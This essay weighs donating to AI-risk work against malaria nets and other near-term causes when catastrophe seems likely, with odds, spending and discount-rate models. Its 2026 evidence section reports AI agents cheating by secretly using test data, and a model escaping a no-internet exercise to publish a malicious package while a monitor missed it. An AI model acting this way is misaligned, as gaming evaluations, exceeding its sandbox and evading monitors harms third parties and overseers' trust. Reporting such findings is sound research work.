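The value of the work drops by a factor of 25 as the probability of catastrophe rises from 50 to 99 percent, but the threshold in the last column is still low in absolute terms. Someone at 99 percent should prefer AI work to nets if a billion dollars would cut the odds of catastrophe by more than about a quarter of one percent. To prefer nets, this person needs to believe both that catastrophe is likely and that the money would have almost no effect on the odds.

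Safety research plausibly reduces the odds of catastrophe by a similar proportion whether the initial risk is high or low. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research passes some unknown threshold, and that uncertainty about the quality follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with slightly fatter tails. Each unit of improvement then shifts the log-odds by the same amount, wherever the threshold is. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on how much a piece of research achieved while disagreeing about how much remains to be done. One researcher who put the risk at 20 percent imagined a great success that lowered his estimate to 10 percent. The same success might lower Yudkowsky's estimate from 99 percent to 98 percent. Both changes cut the odds by a little more than half, but the first saves 800 million lives in expectation and the second 80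 million.

One way the formula can mislead is by treating p as a description of a single situation, when it may be an average over very different ones. A donor might put p at 50 percent because he thinks it equally likely that AI is harmless and that nothing can prevent a catastrophe. Work on AI risk would have no effect in either case, so its value would be zero even though p(1 − p) is at its highest. If he instead thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent, the value is as low as for someone who simply puts it at 99 percent. This is the best version of the malaria donor's argument, but it requires him to be nearly certain that the risk is close to either 0 or 100 percent.

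The formula also treats k as fixed, when a dollar may shift the odds further in a small field than in a large one. Michael Dickens, who has published long accounts of where he donates and why, guessed in 2024 that solving the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend only about $1 billion. If the odds of success are proportional to spending, and are even at $100 billion, then spending $1 billion gives about a 1 percent chance of success. A second billion would add almost a percentage point, while the same billion added to a field that already spends $100 billion would add a quarter of a point. On this assumption, a dollar does about four times as much good when the chance of doom is 99 percent as when it is 50 percent, which is the reverse of what the table suggests. The assumption is generous, because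 a field with a hundredth of the money it needs could have a negligible chance of success.

### Carrying on at 99 percent

Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from near-certain doom. In 2022 he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that people should work to help it at least "die with slightly more dignity". He measured dignity in log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a negligible chance adds one unit, even if the chance rounds to zero percent before and after.

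He did not want people to pretend that their chances were better than they were. He thought that those who bet everything on one unlikely assumption would soon make another, and that their desperate schemes would usually do harm. He argued that if humanity survives, it will be because part of the pessimistic picture was wrong and people who had kept doing serious work were ready to use the opportunity. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim of raising the log-odds but calls the mindset demotivating.

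A commenter showed that log-odds make a poor final goal. An even gamble between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of survival gives a 0.55 percent chance overall, which is better than a certain 0.5 percent. But the gamble has lower average log-odds, so someone who cared only about log-odds would reject it. The defence was that log-odds are a useful short-term guide when many small gains can build on one another. Starting from a 1 percent chance of survival, the first doubling of the odds adds one percentage point, but the seventh adds 17 points, bringing the chance to 56 percent. An early contribution is therefore worth much more than it seems if enough others follow, but very little otherwise.

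None of this gives a donor a way to compare dignity with a child's life. Yudkowsky was addressing people who already worked on the problem and had lost heart. He recommended continuing because he still wanted humanity to survive, however slim its chances. But he said he was taking some time off himself, having worked hardest when survival seemed about as likely as not, because effort mattered most then. Someone who also cares about malaria has to weigh those slim chances against lives that nets would save much more reliably.

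### From alignment research to policy

A donor who thinks nobody will learn in time how to make a superintelligence safe can still fund efforts to delay or prevent its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent most of its existence on alignment research, but announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research from then on. One reader welcomed the change, reasoning that if alignment work cannot go faster, AI development has to go slower, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical ability could do the new job.

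Dickens went through a similar change as a donor. He had worried about AI for about a decade but had never given directly to work on existential risk. He supported animal-focused groups and research into which causes matter most, partly because he disliked how people talked about human extinction while ignoring other sentient beings. In 2024 he decided that he had let this distaste override his reasoning. He expected technical research to fail, and this pessimism led him to favour policy work. In a rough model he built after making up his mind, a donation to policy did about three times as much good as one to research. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio to over 1,000, and it fell below one only if research had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help.

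By the following year, Dickens (2025) was also pessimistic about policy. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he put his p(doom) at around 50 percent and wrote that "There is no good plan". He expected the campaign for a pause in AI development, weaker regulation and alignment research all to fail. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be by luck. For example, superintelligence might be decades away, or a smaller disaster might force world leaders to act. He still planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress, because he thought a global ban on unsafe AI was the least bad plan.

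Even if PauseAI US is the least bad way to reduce AI risk, it is better than malaria nets only if it passes the break-even test. The group has put its yearly budget at $440,000, which would save about 80 people if spent on nets at $5,500 a life. To save as many in expectation, it would have to cut extinction risk by one in 100 million. It would do that if it had a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a treaty that lowers the risk by one percentage point.

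It is hard to be confident that the chance is smaller than that, and just as hard to show that it is larger. Dickens found good evidence that peaceful nationwide protests help their causes, but no good evidence about small protests. The group's protests had produced no large visible effect in the previous year, and he thought most of their value lay in the small chance that they would grow. The record in legislatures is a little better. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with wide support. A year later, legislators in California and New York had passed other AI safety bills, though Dickens called these "far too weak to prevent extinction".

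The success curve is a poor guide to policy work, because a treaty could remove most of a very high risk at once, which is a larger reduction than is possible when the risk starts at 10 percent. A donor who has given up only on alignment therefore has a reason to fund policy work. The argument for leaving the field still holds for a donor who also thinks that no government will ever agree to stop AI development. ScienceMon's lack of "policy conviction" is closer to this second position. His lack of technical skill matters less, since a donor can pay people who have it.

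### Telling useful work from useless work

A donor who believes that some work on AI risk would help still has to choose what to fund. Experts disagree about whether the methods developers use on current models will be enough for much more capable ones, or whether researchers need an entirely new approach. Yudkowsky thought that a plan that seems 40 percent likely to work in such an untested field has practically no chance. Political work is no easier to judge, because most of the information about it comes from the people who do it. Dickens evaluated groups himself because he didn't trust anyone else enough to choose for him.

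Donors can judge bed nets by randomised trials, but they have less evidence about which AI projects work. This matters little if the projects that fail have no effect. If one project in ten succeeds, a donor who picks at random can expect a tenth of what the successful one achieves. An estimate for the whole field already includes the failures. The 80,000 Hours figure behind the price of $375 per life was an estimate of this kind, so a donor who accepts it would count the failures twice by discounting it because many projects will fail.

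Projects that do harm are a more serious problem. Suppose a programme has a chance q of lowering the risk and a chance 1 − q of raising it by the same amount. Its expected effect is then 2q − 1 times what it would be if it were certain to help. If q is 60 percent, the expected effect falls to a fifth, and the twelvefold lead over nets in the 2022 comparison would shrink to 2.4. At 54 percent, the lead would disappear. A donor could therefore prefer nets even if they think safety work is slightly more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

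### Harm from safety work

Work on AI risk has plausibly caused serious harm in at least one case. Dickens wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings appear to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which he thinks greatly increased the risk. He did not blame the institute, because nobody could have predicted this, but donors cannot avoid unpredictable harm by choosing carefully. He also thought that a large minority of people in AI safety were making things worse in foreseeable ways. *List of arguments against working on AI safety* mentions two other ways in which advocacy could backfire: it may draw talented people into building more capable AI, and it may intensify the race between developers.

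How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another company would have done the same work a year later, the warnings brought that work forward by a year. They also helped to create today's research field and political concern about AI risk, and some of the people involved might now reduce the risk by more than the earlier start raised it.

Commenters under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a forum post, disagreed about whether AI safety work had been worthwhile on balance. One described how someone could easily believe that effective altruism would have achieved more by sticking to malaria nets and cage-free hens. The same commenter had once thought AI was a "nothingburger" and now accepted that the AI safety community had been right about the speed of progress, but said that whether it had changed the risk was "a different debate". This matters for donors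 because a good record of predicting a danger is only weak evidence of an ability to reduce it.

A philosophical argument goes further, and concludes that safety measures can be harmful even when they work as intended. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and help her to climb higher. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she will fall anyway and a higher fall is worse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

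1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

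Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some, and that even if the two were evenly matched, one bad moment would be enough. They give much the same answer to those who would limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would. Others object to considering only the first failure, since people learn from disasters. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb.

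The first premise matters less than one might expect. Suppose an unprotected AI would fail early and kill a million people, while a protected one, if it failed, would fail late and kill everyone. If the early failure ended AI development, withholding protection would be right unless protection offered at least a 99.99 percent chance of avoiding failure. But if developers carried on and built equally powerful AI anyway, withholding protection would only have added a million deaths. The argument therefore depends on an early disaster stopping or slowing AI development. Cappelen and colleagues accept that preventing an early disaster is right if later ones will happen regardless. They doubt that AI is such a case, partly because a small disaster may lead people to prevent a larger one, and partly because AI that seems safe attracts investment, which brings the larger one closer.

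This may be true of some safety research, especially if it makes products easier to sell. But the argument does not count against trying to stop AI development, which in the analogy means getting the climber off the rock. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument. A donor convinced by it has a reason to move money from alignment research to a campaign like the one Dickens supports, and only then to compare that campaign with bed nets.

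### Evidence from 2026

Most of these doubts date from a time when AI systems could do little alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score on public safety tests and tried again. Agents could not use the test questions for training, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

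For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for fixing one of seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for the humans, according to Anthropic. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

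The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score for each fault was the best of about 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by secretly using test data. Still, the result counts against the belief that alignment research is bound to be too slow. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task is closer to the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

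The results are less informative about whether anyone can recognise success. Chen and colleagues used only faults that already had a public test, partly so that tests rather than human opinion would decide whether a fix had worked. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that agents could do a huge amount of useful work on better ways to evaluate AI. But much alignment research involves questions without a clear test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing answers to those questions with errors that neither they nor humans notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing they had made it safe.

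Developers have already missed serious faults in this way. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Work can therefore reduce these faults, but Anthropic discovered how bad they were only after the damage.

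If the new evidence of modest progress lowers a donor's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 99 to 90 percent, the success curve makes the same cut in the odds worth nine times as much. But progress by AI companies can also leave less for a donor to do. A company that can run an agent for $4 an hour hardly needs donations to correct faults that it can already measure. Donors are more likely to make a difference by funding work that companies have less reason to pay for, such as independent checks on their claims or campaigns for regulation.

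At least one AI company has also moved closer to the view of the donors who turned to policy. In 2024 Dickens accused Anthropic of speeding up AI development while claiming to act for safety. Anthropic now says that safety and security must mature faster than capabilities advance, and gives this as one reason for supporting "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". This makes a slowdown somewhat easier to imagine than in 2024, although supporting a coordinated slowdown does not commit a company to slowing down alone.

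## How an expected catastrophe changes the value of near-term help

A donor who expects a catastrophe and sees no way to prevent it still has to work out what near-term help is worth in the time left. ScienceMon concluded that such help is urgent, because a dollar saved until 2040 would achieve nothing, whether superintelligence had gone horribly or wonderfully by then.

### Giving now or saving

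The argument for giving now applies to every cause. A donation to AI safety in 2040 would be just as useless as one to global health if superintelligence had already arrived. To justify giving to global health in particular, ScienceMon also needs the claim that a donor can do little about AI.

Caleb Maresca, replying on the forum, doubted that there are only two outcomes. AI might replace almost all human labour without killing anyone. People's wealth would then depend mostly on how much capital they already owned, and billions might have neither work nor savings. A donor who had saved would have far more to give when people badly needed it. Maresca added that a future that goes well for people may still go badly for animals.

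The more the savings earn, the less likely such a future has to be for saving to beat giving now. A dollar invested at 5 percent above inflation grows to about $2.08 in fifteen years. If help costs the same in 2040 as today, saving beats giving only if the chance that money is still useful is above 48 percent. But in Maresca's scenario, returns are high in the same world where people need the money. At 20 percent a year, the dollar grows to about $15, and a 7 percent chance of that world is enough to justify saving.

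Tristan Cook, another forum member, still favoured faster giving. He thought that humanity would most likely die or lose control, and that even a good outcome would probably be too strange for private wealth to matter. Jackson Wagner called Maresca's future "pretty specific" and pointed out that everyone else would have more money too. Wagner's second point is the stronger objection, because other rich donors would fund the cheapest ways of helping first, and $15 might then buy less than $1 buys today. That objection fails if the newly rich do not give. ScienceMon's conclusion therefore depends on how generous the owners of capital would be, as well as on the chance of extinction.

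Even if AI goes well, people might remain in need for years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argued in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* that inventing a cure does not ensure that patients receive it. Excellent HIV drugs exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that brought them to patients, and an estimated 14 million people will die as a result between 2025 and 2030. When Albert (2025) asked in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* why anyone who expects superintelligence would fund other causes, a commenter answered that even if AI is certain to end all disease in five years, many children will die of malaria before then.

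### How many years a saved child would get

A catastrophe would also kill the people a donation saves. One forum user suggested that if AI safety is doomed, donors should focus on the great global health programmes available today. Another replied that the people saved would then not live long, so the near-term donation would lose value too, and said that a proper answer would need a worked example. The first user changed their view before anyone had provided one.

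Suppose a net saves a child who could then live another 60 years, and there is a probability p that AI kills everyone in year 8. The years the child can expect are

60 × (1 − p) + 8 × p

The table shows this alongside the success curve, on which the same AI work does the most good when survival and extinction are equally likely.

| p(doom) | Years the saved child can expect | Value of the same AI work, compared with 50% | Cut in the odds at which $1 billion of AI work saves as many years of life as nets |
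|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.6 | 64% | 0.022% |
| 50% | 34 | 100% | 0.0095% |
| 73% | 22 | 79% | 0.0078% |
| 90% | 13.2 | 36% | 0.010% |
| 99% | 8.5 | 4% | 0.060% |
| 99.9% | 8.1 | 0.4% | 0.57% |

The last column assumes that nets save one life per $5,500 and uses the simplified population from earlier, in which the average person alive today would lose about 32 years of life to a catastrophe in year 8.

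As p(doom) rises from 50 to 99 percent, the value of the net falls fourfold and the value of the AI work falls about 25-fold, so the net gains about sixfold relative to the AI work. Nearly all of that gain comes after 90 percent. From 50 to 90 percent, the two values fall by almost the same proportion, and AI work compares best with nets at about 73 percent. Pessimism therefore gives a donor whose p(doom) is 80 percent no reason to prefer nets. It does give one to a donor at 99 percent, because the child still gets eight years however high p(doom) goes, while the chance of survival that AI work could increase is almost zero.

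The objection still weakens the pessimist's case. If a donor puts the odds of catastrophe at 99 percent and counts lives, a billion dollars of AI work has to achieve a 0.23 percent cut in those odds to match nets. If the donor counts years of life instead, a 0.06 percent cut is enough.

These figures assume that either everyone dies in year 8 or AI has no effect on the child's life. They count every year of life equally, and they rely on the success curve, which may not fit work towards a treaty. If the probability of catastrophe is high, an earlier date makes the net much less valuable. At 99 percent, moving the catastrophe from year 8 to year 3 cuts the child's expected years from 8.5 to 3.6. If AI took permanent control but left people alive, the child might keep most of the 60 years.

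Good outcomes could also make the child's life longer. If safe AI doubled the 60 years to 120, the child could expect more than 60 years in total as long as p(doom) was below 54 percent. A net would then be more valuable than in a world without AI. Longer lives would also make preventing the catastrophe more valuable, so they give no special reason to choose nets over AI work. But they are a reason to choose nets over programmes that raise incomes, since extra income matters less in a world that AI has made rich.

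### Cook's model of fast and slow help

In 2022 Cook modelled how a funder of near-term causes should spend if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) might arrive soon. He divided programmes into two types. *Fast interventions* provide all their benefit within about a year. Examples are pain relief and paying people to eat fewer animal products, if they return to their old diet afterwards. *Slow interventions*, such as education or animal welfare laws, help in the first year and keep helping for many more.

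Cook thought that most of the best near-term programmes were slow to produce benefits, and argued that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same programmes were still the best when only the first year counted. A commenter suggested possible replacements, including bed nets that are much cheaper but wear out within a year, and HIV treatment that costs too much to provide for a lifetime but could keep someone alive until a safe superintelligence arrives.

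In the model, the funder has money M, earns interest at rate r, and chooses each year how much to spend on fast help, F, and slow help, S:

change in M = rM − F − S

Slow spending builds up a stock, G, of programmes that are still doing good. The stock wears away at rate λ:

change in G = a × S^α − λG

The constant a measures how effective slow spending is, and α, which is below one when returns diminish, makes each extra dollar do less than the one before. The funder then maximises the total good done over time:

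∫ [(b × F)^β + G] × P(no AGI by t) × e^(−kt) dt

The parameters b and β play the same roles for fast spending as a and α do for slow spending. Each year's benefit is weighted by P(no AGI by t), the chance that AGI has not arrived by time t. The factor e^(−kt) discounts later benefits for other reasons, such as other extinction risks. Another term allows for a one-year warning, after which the funder spends all remaining money on fast help.

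Cook ran two examples that differ only in the AI timeline. The funder spends more on fast help under the shorter timeline, which gives a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040, than under the longer one, which gives 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2061. In both examples, the best fast programme does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but a quarter as much over the long run. Both also assume that capital grows at 5 percent, other discounting is 3 percent, and the warning has a 50 percent chance.

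The same inputs imply that the slow programme's benefit fades by about 5 percent a year. With the 3 percent discount, the first dollar does as much good in either programme when the chance of AGI is about 13 percent a year, or about 50 percent within five years. Seen from 2022, even the shorter timeline put the chance at only about 8 percent a year, so the first dollar should go to slow help in both examples. The funder still buys some fast help, partly because, as Cook noted, the best slow opportunities run out. Cook himself concluded only that funders should move marginally towards fast programmes and spend somewhat sooner.

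Cook warned that his model is illustrative and that its results are sensitive to the inputs. The model compresses the AI timeline into a finite period, which distorts the probabilities at the end, and it assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time. It also assumes that slow programmes produce no further benefit once AGI arrives. That is true if AGI causes extinction, but an animal welfare law could survive a peaceful transition.

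Wagner made the remark about parody in reply to this proposal. The remark applies to the model because Cook's funder can only choose between fast and slow help, while a real funder could try to influence how AGI turns out. Cook first answered "Fair enough". He predicted that the idea would seem less odd as AGI came closer, and thought that even a small chance of needing it justified some planning, given how much money funders had set aside for near-term causes. In 2025 he agreed that dumping money at the last minute was "a bit silly" and defended only a higher rate of spending.

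A funder who waited for a one-year warning of catastrophe would probably find few organisations able to spend a fortune well. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, explained in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that charities have to make more ambitious plans, hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use much more money.

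### Health, cash, schooling and farm animals

The next table applies the same calculation to five kinds of programme, again with the catastrophe in year 8. Every row simplifies the timing of the benefits. The schooling row takes its timing from GiveWell's model of deworming, in which children earn more from year 8 to year 48.

| Programme | When the benefit arrives | Share of value left at a p(doom) of 50% | Share left at 99% |
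|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for food and medicine | within a year | 100% | 100% |
| Farm-animal reform | evenly over ten years, from year 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Bed nets | 60 years of a child's life | 57% | 14% |
| Schooling | higher income from year 8 to year 48 | 50% | 1% |
| Climate mitigation | rising steadily from zero over a century | 50% | 2% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, the slowest programmes keep half their value, so a donor who thought one of them more than twice as good as cash should still prefer it. Speed matters more than almost anything else only when catastrophe is nearly certain. The shares don't measure how much good a programme does to begin with, so a net that keeps 14 percent of its value still beats cash if it would have done more than seven times as much good without a catastrophe.

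Human extinction would cut short the benefit of malaria nets, because most of what a net gives a child is the decades of life after it has worn out. A commenter under Rethink Priorities' essay overlooked this, arguing that because nets last only about three years, AI should not affect anyone's willingness to fund them unless it changes things within about four. That reasoning does apply to the possibility that AI makes nets unnecessary, for example by ending malaria.

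Money given for nets today may also take a while to help anyone. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (Lewars, 2026) describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each, but distributing them will take three years. Lewars, who advises large donors and runs a competing health fund, warned that GiveWell may take longer to spend new donations. Suppose the net reaches the child in year 3 and again gives the child 60 more years if no catastrophe comes. At a p(doom) of 99 percent, the delay reduces the child's expected years of life from 8.5 to about 5.5. At 50 percent, it removes only 1.5 years out of 34. A donor who follows ScienceMon's reasoning and thinks catastrophe is very likely should ask a charity when it will spend the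 money, as well as how many lives it saves.

The expected date of a catastrophe can affect how a donor chooses to give cash. According to *Why UBI won’t save us from AI*, small regular payments are very good at helping people eat and get healthcare, while larger lump sums can help them build a source of income. That income takes time to arrive and may last for decades, so someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years has a reason to prefer the regular payments.

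Schooling programmes can work quickly and still take a long time to benefit pupils. Häberli (2025), in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, argued that every cause should plan for AI to reshape the world within 10 to 15 years, and gave two trials of AI tutors as examples of what might change. In a Nigerian trial of about 800 pupils aged 15 and 16, one group studied English with a chatbot twice a week for six weeks and reportedly gained the equivalent of two years of typical learning. In Ghana, pupils who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, compared with 2.12 for pupils without it, though a quarter of the 637 pupils dropped out of the study.

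Faster learning could bring wages forward for a Nigerian 16-year-old who starts work soon, but not for a child of eight, so a donor with a short AI timeline should prefer tutoring for older pupils, other things equal. Imagine Worldwide teaches young children in Malawi to read and count on tablets. Vadim Albinsky of the charity evaluator Founders Pledge estimated that, by raising the children's later income, this does 11 times as much good as cash from the charity GiveDirectly. If none of that income arrives before year 8 and the cash helps at once, the tablets are still better than the cash unless p(doom) is above about 91 percent.

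Farm-animal reforms can do a lot of good even if a catastrophe cuts them short, because they affect so many animals each year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) projects that reforms already won will improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over ten years, if they stay in place. If a similar reform took effect quickly, most of its benefit would come before a catastrophe in the mid-2030s. A campaign for a law that takes effect in 2035 would lose nearly all its value in the same scenario. One commenter under Häberli's post, who works on AI safety, said their second choice would be animal work that produces results in under five years. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought that donations to the Shrimp Welfare Project would be extremely cost-effective even if the world were certain to end in ten years, though that depends heavily on how much a shrimp's suffering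 counts.

AI might also make such reforms unnecessary by producing meat without animals. In its essay, Rethink Priorities expected this to take years even with a cheap method, because companies have to build factories and people have been slow to accept substitutes. It also warned that AI could expand factory farming by making it more profitable. Some commenters thought the factories could be built much faster, perhaps within a couple of years. A reform that helps hens next year keeps most of its value in either case.

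### Climate mitigation

Climate work is the hardest near-term cause to combine with a belief in an early catastrophe. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and much of the harm that an emissions cut prevents would occur after 2050 (about 94 percent, on the pattern assumed in the table).

At a p(doom) of 50 percent the loss is surprisingly small, since climate work keeps half its value and bed nets keep 57 percent. The value of a climate donation comes from scenarios in which AI arrives late or does no great harm. Patrick Hoang, a student, put the chance of transformative AI at 25 percent by 2040 and 50 percent by 2060. Given that forecast, he was plainly right to call it "silly" to ignore everything that happens after 2040.

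A good outcome from AI could also reduce the value of cutting emissions today, by making clean energy cheap or removing carbon from the air. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in year 8, a 25 percent chance that AI solves the climate problem before most of the damage occurs, and a 25 percent chance that neither happens. Mitigation then keeps only about a quarter of its value. Malaria nets would keep 57 percent, since a child who has died of malaria cannot benefit from what AI invents later. Rethink Priorities' writers thought AI might not help much with some large climate projects. That is plausible where the obstacle is political, such as a government that protects its coal mines, but less plausible where the obstacle is the price of a technology.

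Another defence of climate projects is that some of their benefits come sooner. Burning less coal puts less soot into the air, so people nearby can breathe more easily the same year. This is a good reason to close a power station beside a large city, even if the world may end in ten years, but it doesn't support protecting a remote forest or developing low-carbon cement. If cleaner air in the first few years makes up a fifth of a project's value, a donor who is nearly certain of catastrophe should judge the project as a health programme and compare only that fifth with the value of bed nets or cash transfers.

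Climate work might also reduce the danger from AI itself. Rethink Priorities speculated that better climate prospects could make countries more prosperous and cooperative, easing the tensions that make AI harder to manage. But cutting emissions in 2026 will hardly change the weather by 2034, so it can do little to prevent disputes over water or harvests before then. Help with adaptation, such as flood defences and drought-resistant crops, could work within that time. The argument for mitigation is stronger if dangerous AI is several decades away, but a donor who believes that has little difficulty justifying near-term work anyway.

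None of these defences justifies ordinary mitigation for someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Such a donor would need a reason that does not depend on how much good the donation does, such as a duty not to add to the harm.

### The same programme under two forecasts

GiveWell's model of deworming makes it possible to test a slow programme in more detail. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* sets out the formula. If d is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay, then one year's benefit is worth r = 1 / (1 + d) times the previous year's. With gains that begin after 8 years and last for 40, the programme's value is proportional to

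r^8 × (1 − r^40) / (1 − r)

GiveWell (2020) set the discount rate, d, at 4 percent. Of this, 1.7 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and need extra income less, and 0.9 points cover benefits that compound over time, such as better nutrition. The other 1.4 points cover the yearly chance that an upheaval, such as a catastrophe, political instability or major economic change, prevents the gain.

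In 2022, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that the 1.4 points in GiveWell's discount rate were too low (TAI stands for transformative AI). One researcher's forecast of even odds of TAI by 2040 implied a 3.8 percent chance each year from AI alone, and a survey with a median date of 2059 implied 1.9 percent. Raising the discount rate from 4 to 7 percent would cut the value of deworming by about 45 percent.

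Two people making forecasts in 2026 could differ by much more. Suppose one gives even odds of transformative AI by 2030 and the other gives even odds by 2050. If each assumes the same chance every year, that chance is about 16 percent for the first and 3 percent for the second. Suppose also that transformative AI ends the income gains from deworming, either because everyone dies or because everyone becomes rich. Adding these annual chances to GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate gives the following results for deworming. For nets, the calculation assumes that transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone when it arrives, and that nothing else cuts the 60 years short.

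| Forecast of even odds | Value of deworming left | Years a child saved by a net can expect |
|---|---|---|
| by 2050 | 55% | 44 out of 60 |
| by 2030 | 6% | 33 out of 60 |

The short forecast leaves almost no case for deworming, but the net keeps more than half its value. The value of deworming depends on when AI arrives, even if AI does no harm. The donor's p(doom) matters much more for the net, because the net's value depends on whether AI kills people.

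The 6 percent figure is probably too low. A commenter on the 2022 critique noted that AI might take years to affect the poorest countries. A five-year lag would raise it to about 15 percent.

Uncertainty about the date also raises the value of slow programmes. A donor who thinks the two forecasts equally likely should average the results, which leaves 31 percent of the value of deworming. Using a single yearly chance of catastrophe halfway between the two leaves only 17 percent. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* makes the general point that a discount rate lower than expected raises the value of a slow programme by more than a rate higher by the same amount reduces it.

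### Whether funders adjust for AI timelines

GiveWell does not appear to have published an adjustment for AI timelines. Its 1.4 points could include AI, but the 2020 note does not mention it. GiveWell also applied the discount only to income and not to deaths averted. SoGive, a charity research group, criticised this in its review of the discount rates, arguing that the risk of catastrophe should count in the same way for both. Applying the full 1.4 points to a child's 60 years would reduce them to about 41. Only some of the 1.4 points should apply to deaths averted, because a change in the economy can wipe out an income gain without killing anyone.

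Economists who have examined GiveWell's discount rate disagree much less than AI forecasters do. GiveWell commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell’s discount rate* in 2023, and three evaluators later assessed it. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) recommends 4.3 percent instead of GiveWell's 4 percent. A forecast of even odds of catastrophe by 2050 would add almost three percentage points to the rate, and a forecast of even odds by 2030 would add about sixteen. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports a dispute that matters more for comparisons between charities. GiveWell's 4 percent applies to the logarithm of income, and is equivalent to over 7 percent on income measured in dollars.

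In an August 2026 podcast, GiveWell discussed using AI to find errors in its models. It had also been expanding its work on programmes that raise incomes, and created a research team for them in September 2025. The long-term effects of these programmes are the part of GiveWell's work most exposed to an early AI transition.

Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge that ScienceMon signed, has considered extinction risk when valuing future donations. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a member of its research team converted Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over a century into about 0.2 percent a year. The organisation discounts future donations by 3.5 percent a year, mainly because it expects the cost-effectiveness of charities to change.

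A model posted on a forum for dividing donations between causes cuts the value of all work outside AI by 40 percent. Its creator chose the figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and hoped to replace it with something better. A flat cut lowers the value of a month of food and a child's future wages by the same proportion. For a funder choosing among near-term programmes, the main effect of an early catastrophe is the loss of benefits that would have come later, and a flat cut misses this.

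Among large funders, Coefficient Giving has gone furthest in spending sooner. In July 2026 it raised that year's funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects much more money for global health in future and wants to save lives while that is still cheap and help charities grow. It gave AI as a secondary reason, saying that the likelier or sooner transformative AI is, the faster it wants to spend a fixed budget for global health. To spend more, it also raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from about $50 to about $100.

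Coefficient Giving makes only the hopeful half of ScienceMon's argument. It expects that AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid, but it does not say that people should receive help now because they may soon be dead. It also continues to expand its work on AI risk, so its faster spending on health does not mean that it has given up on preventing a catastrophe.

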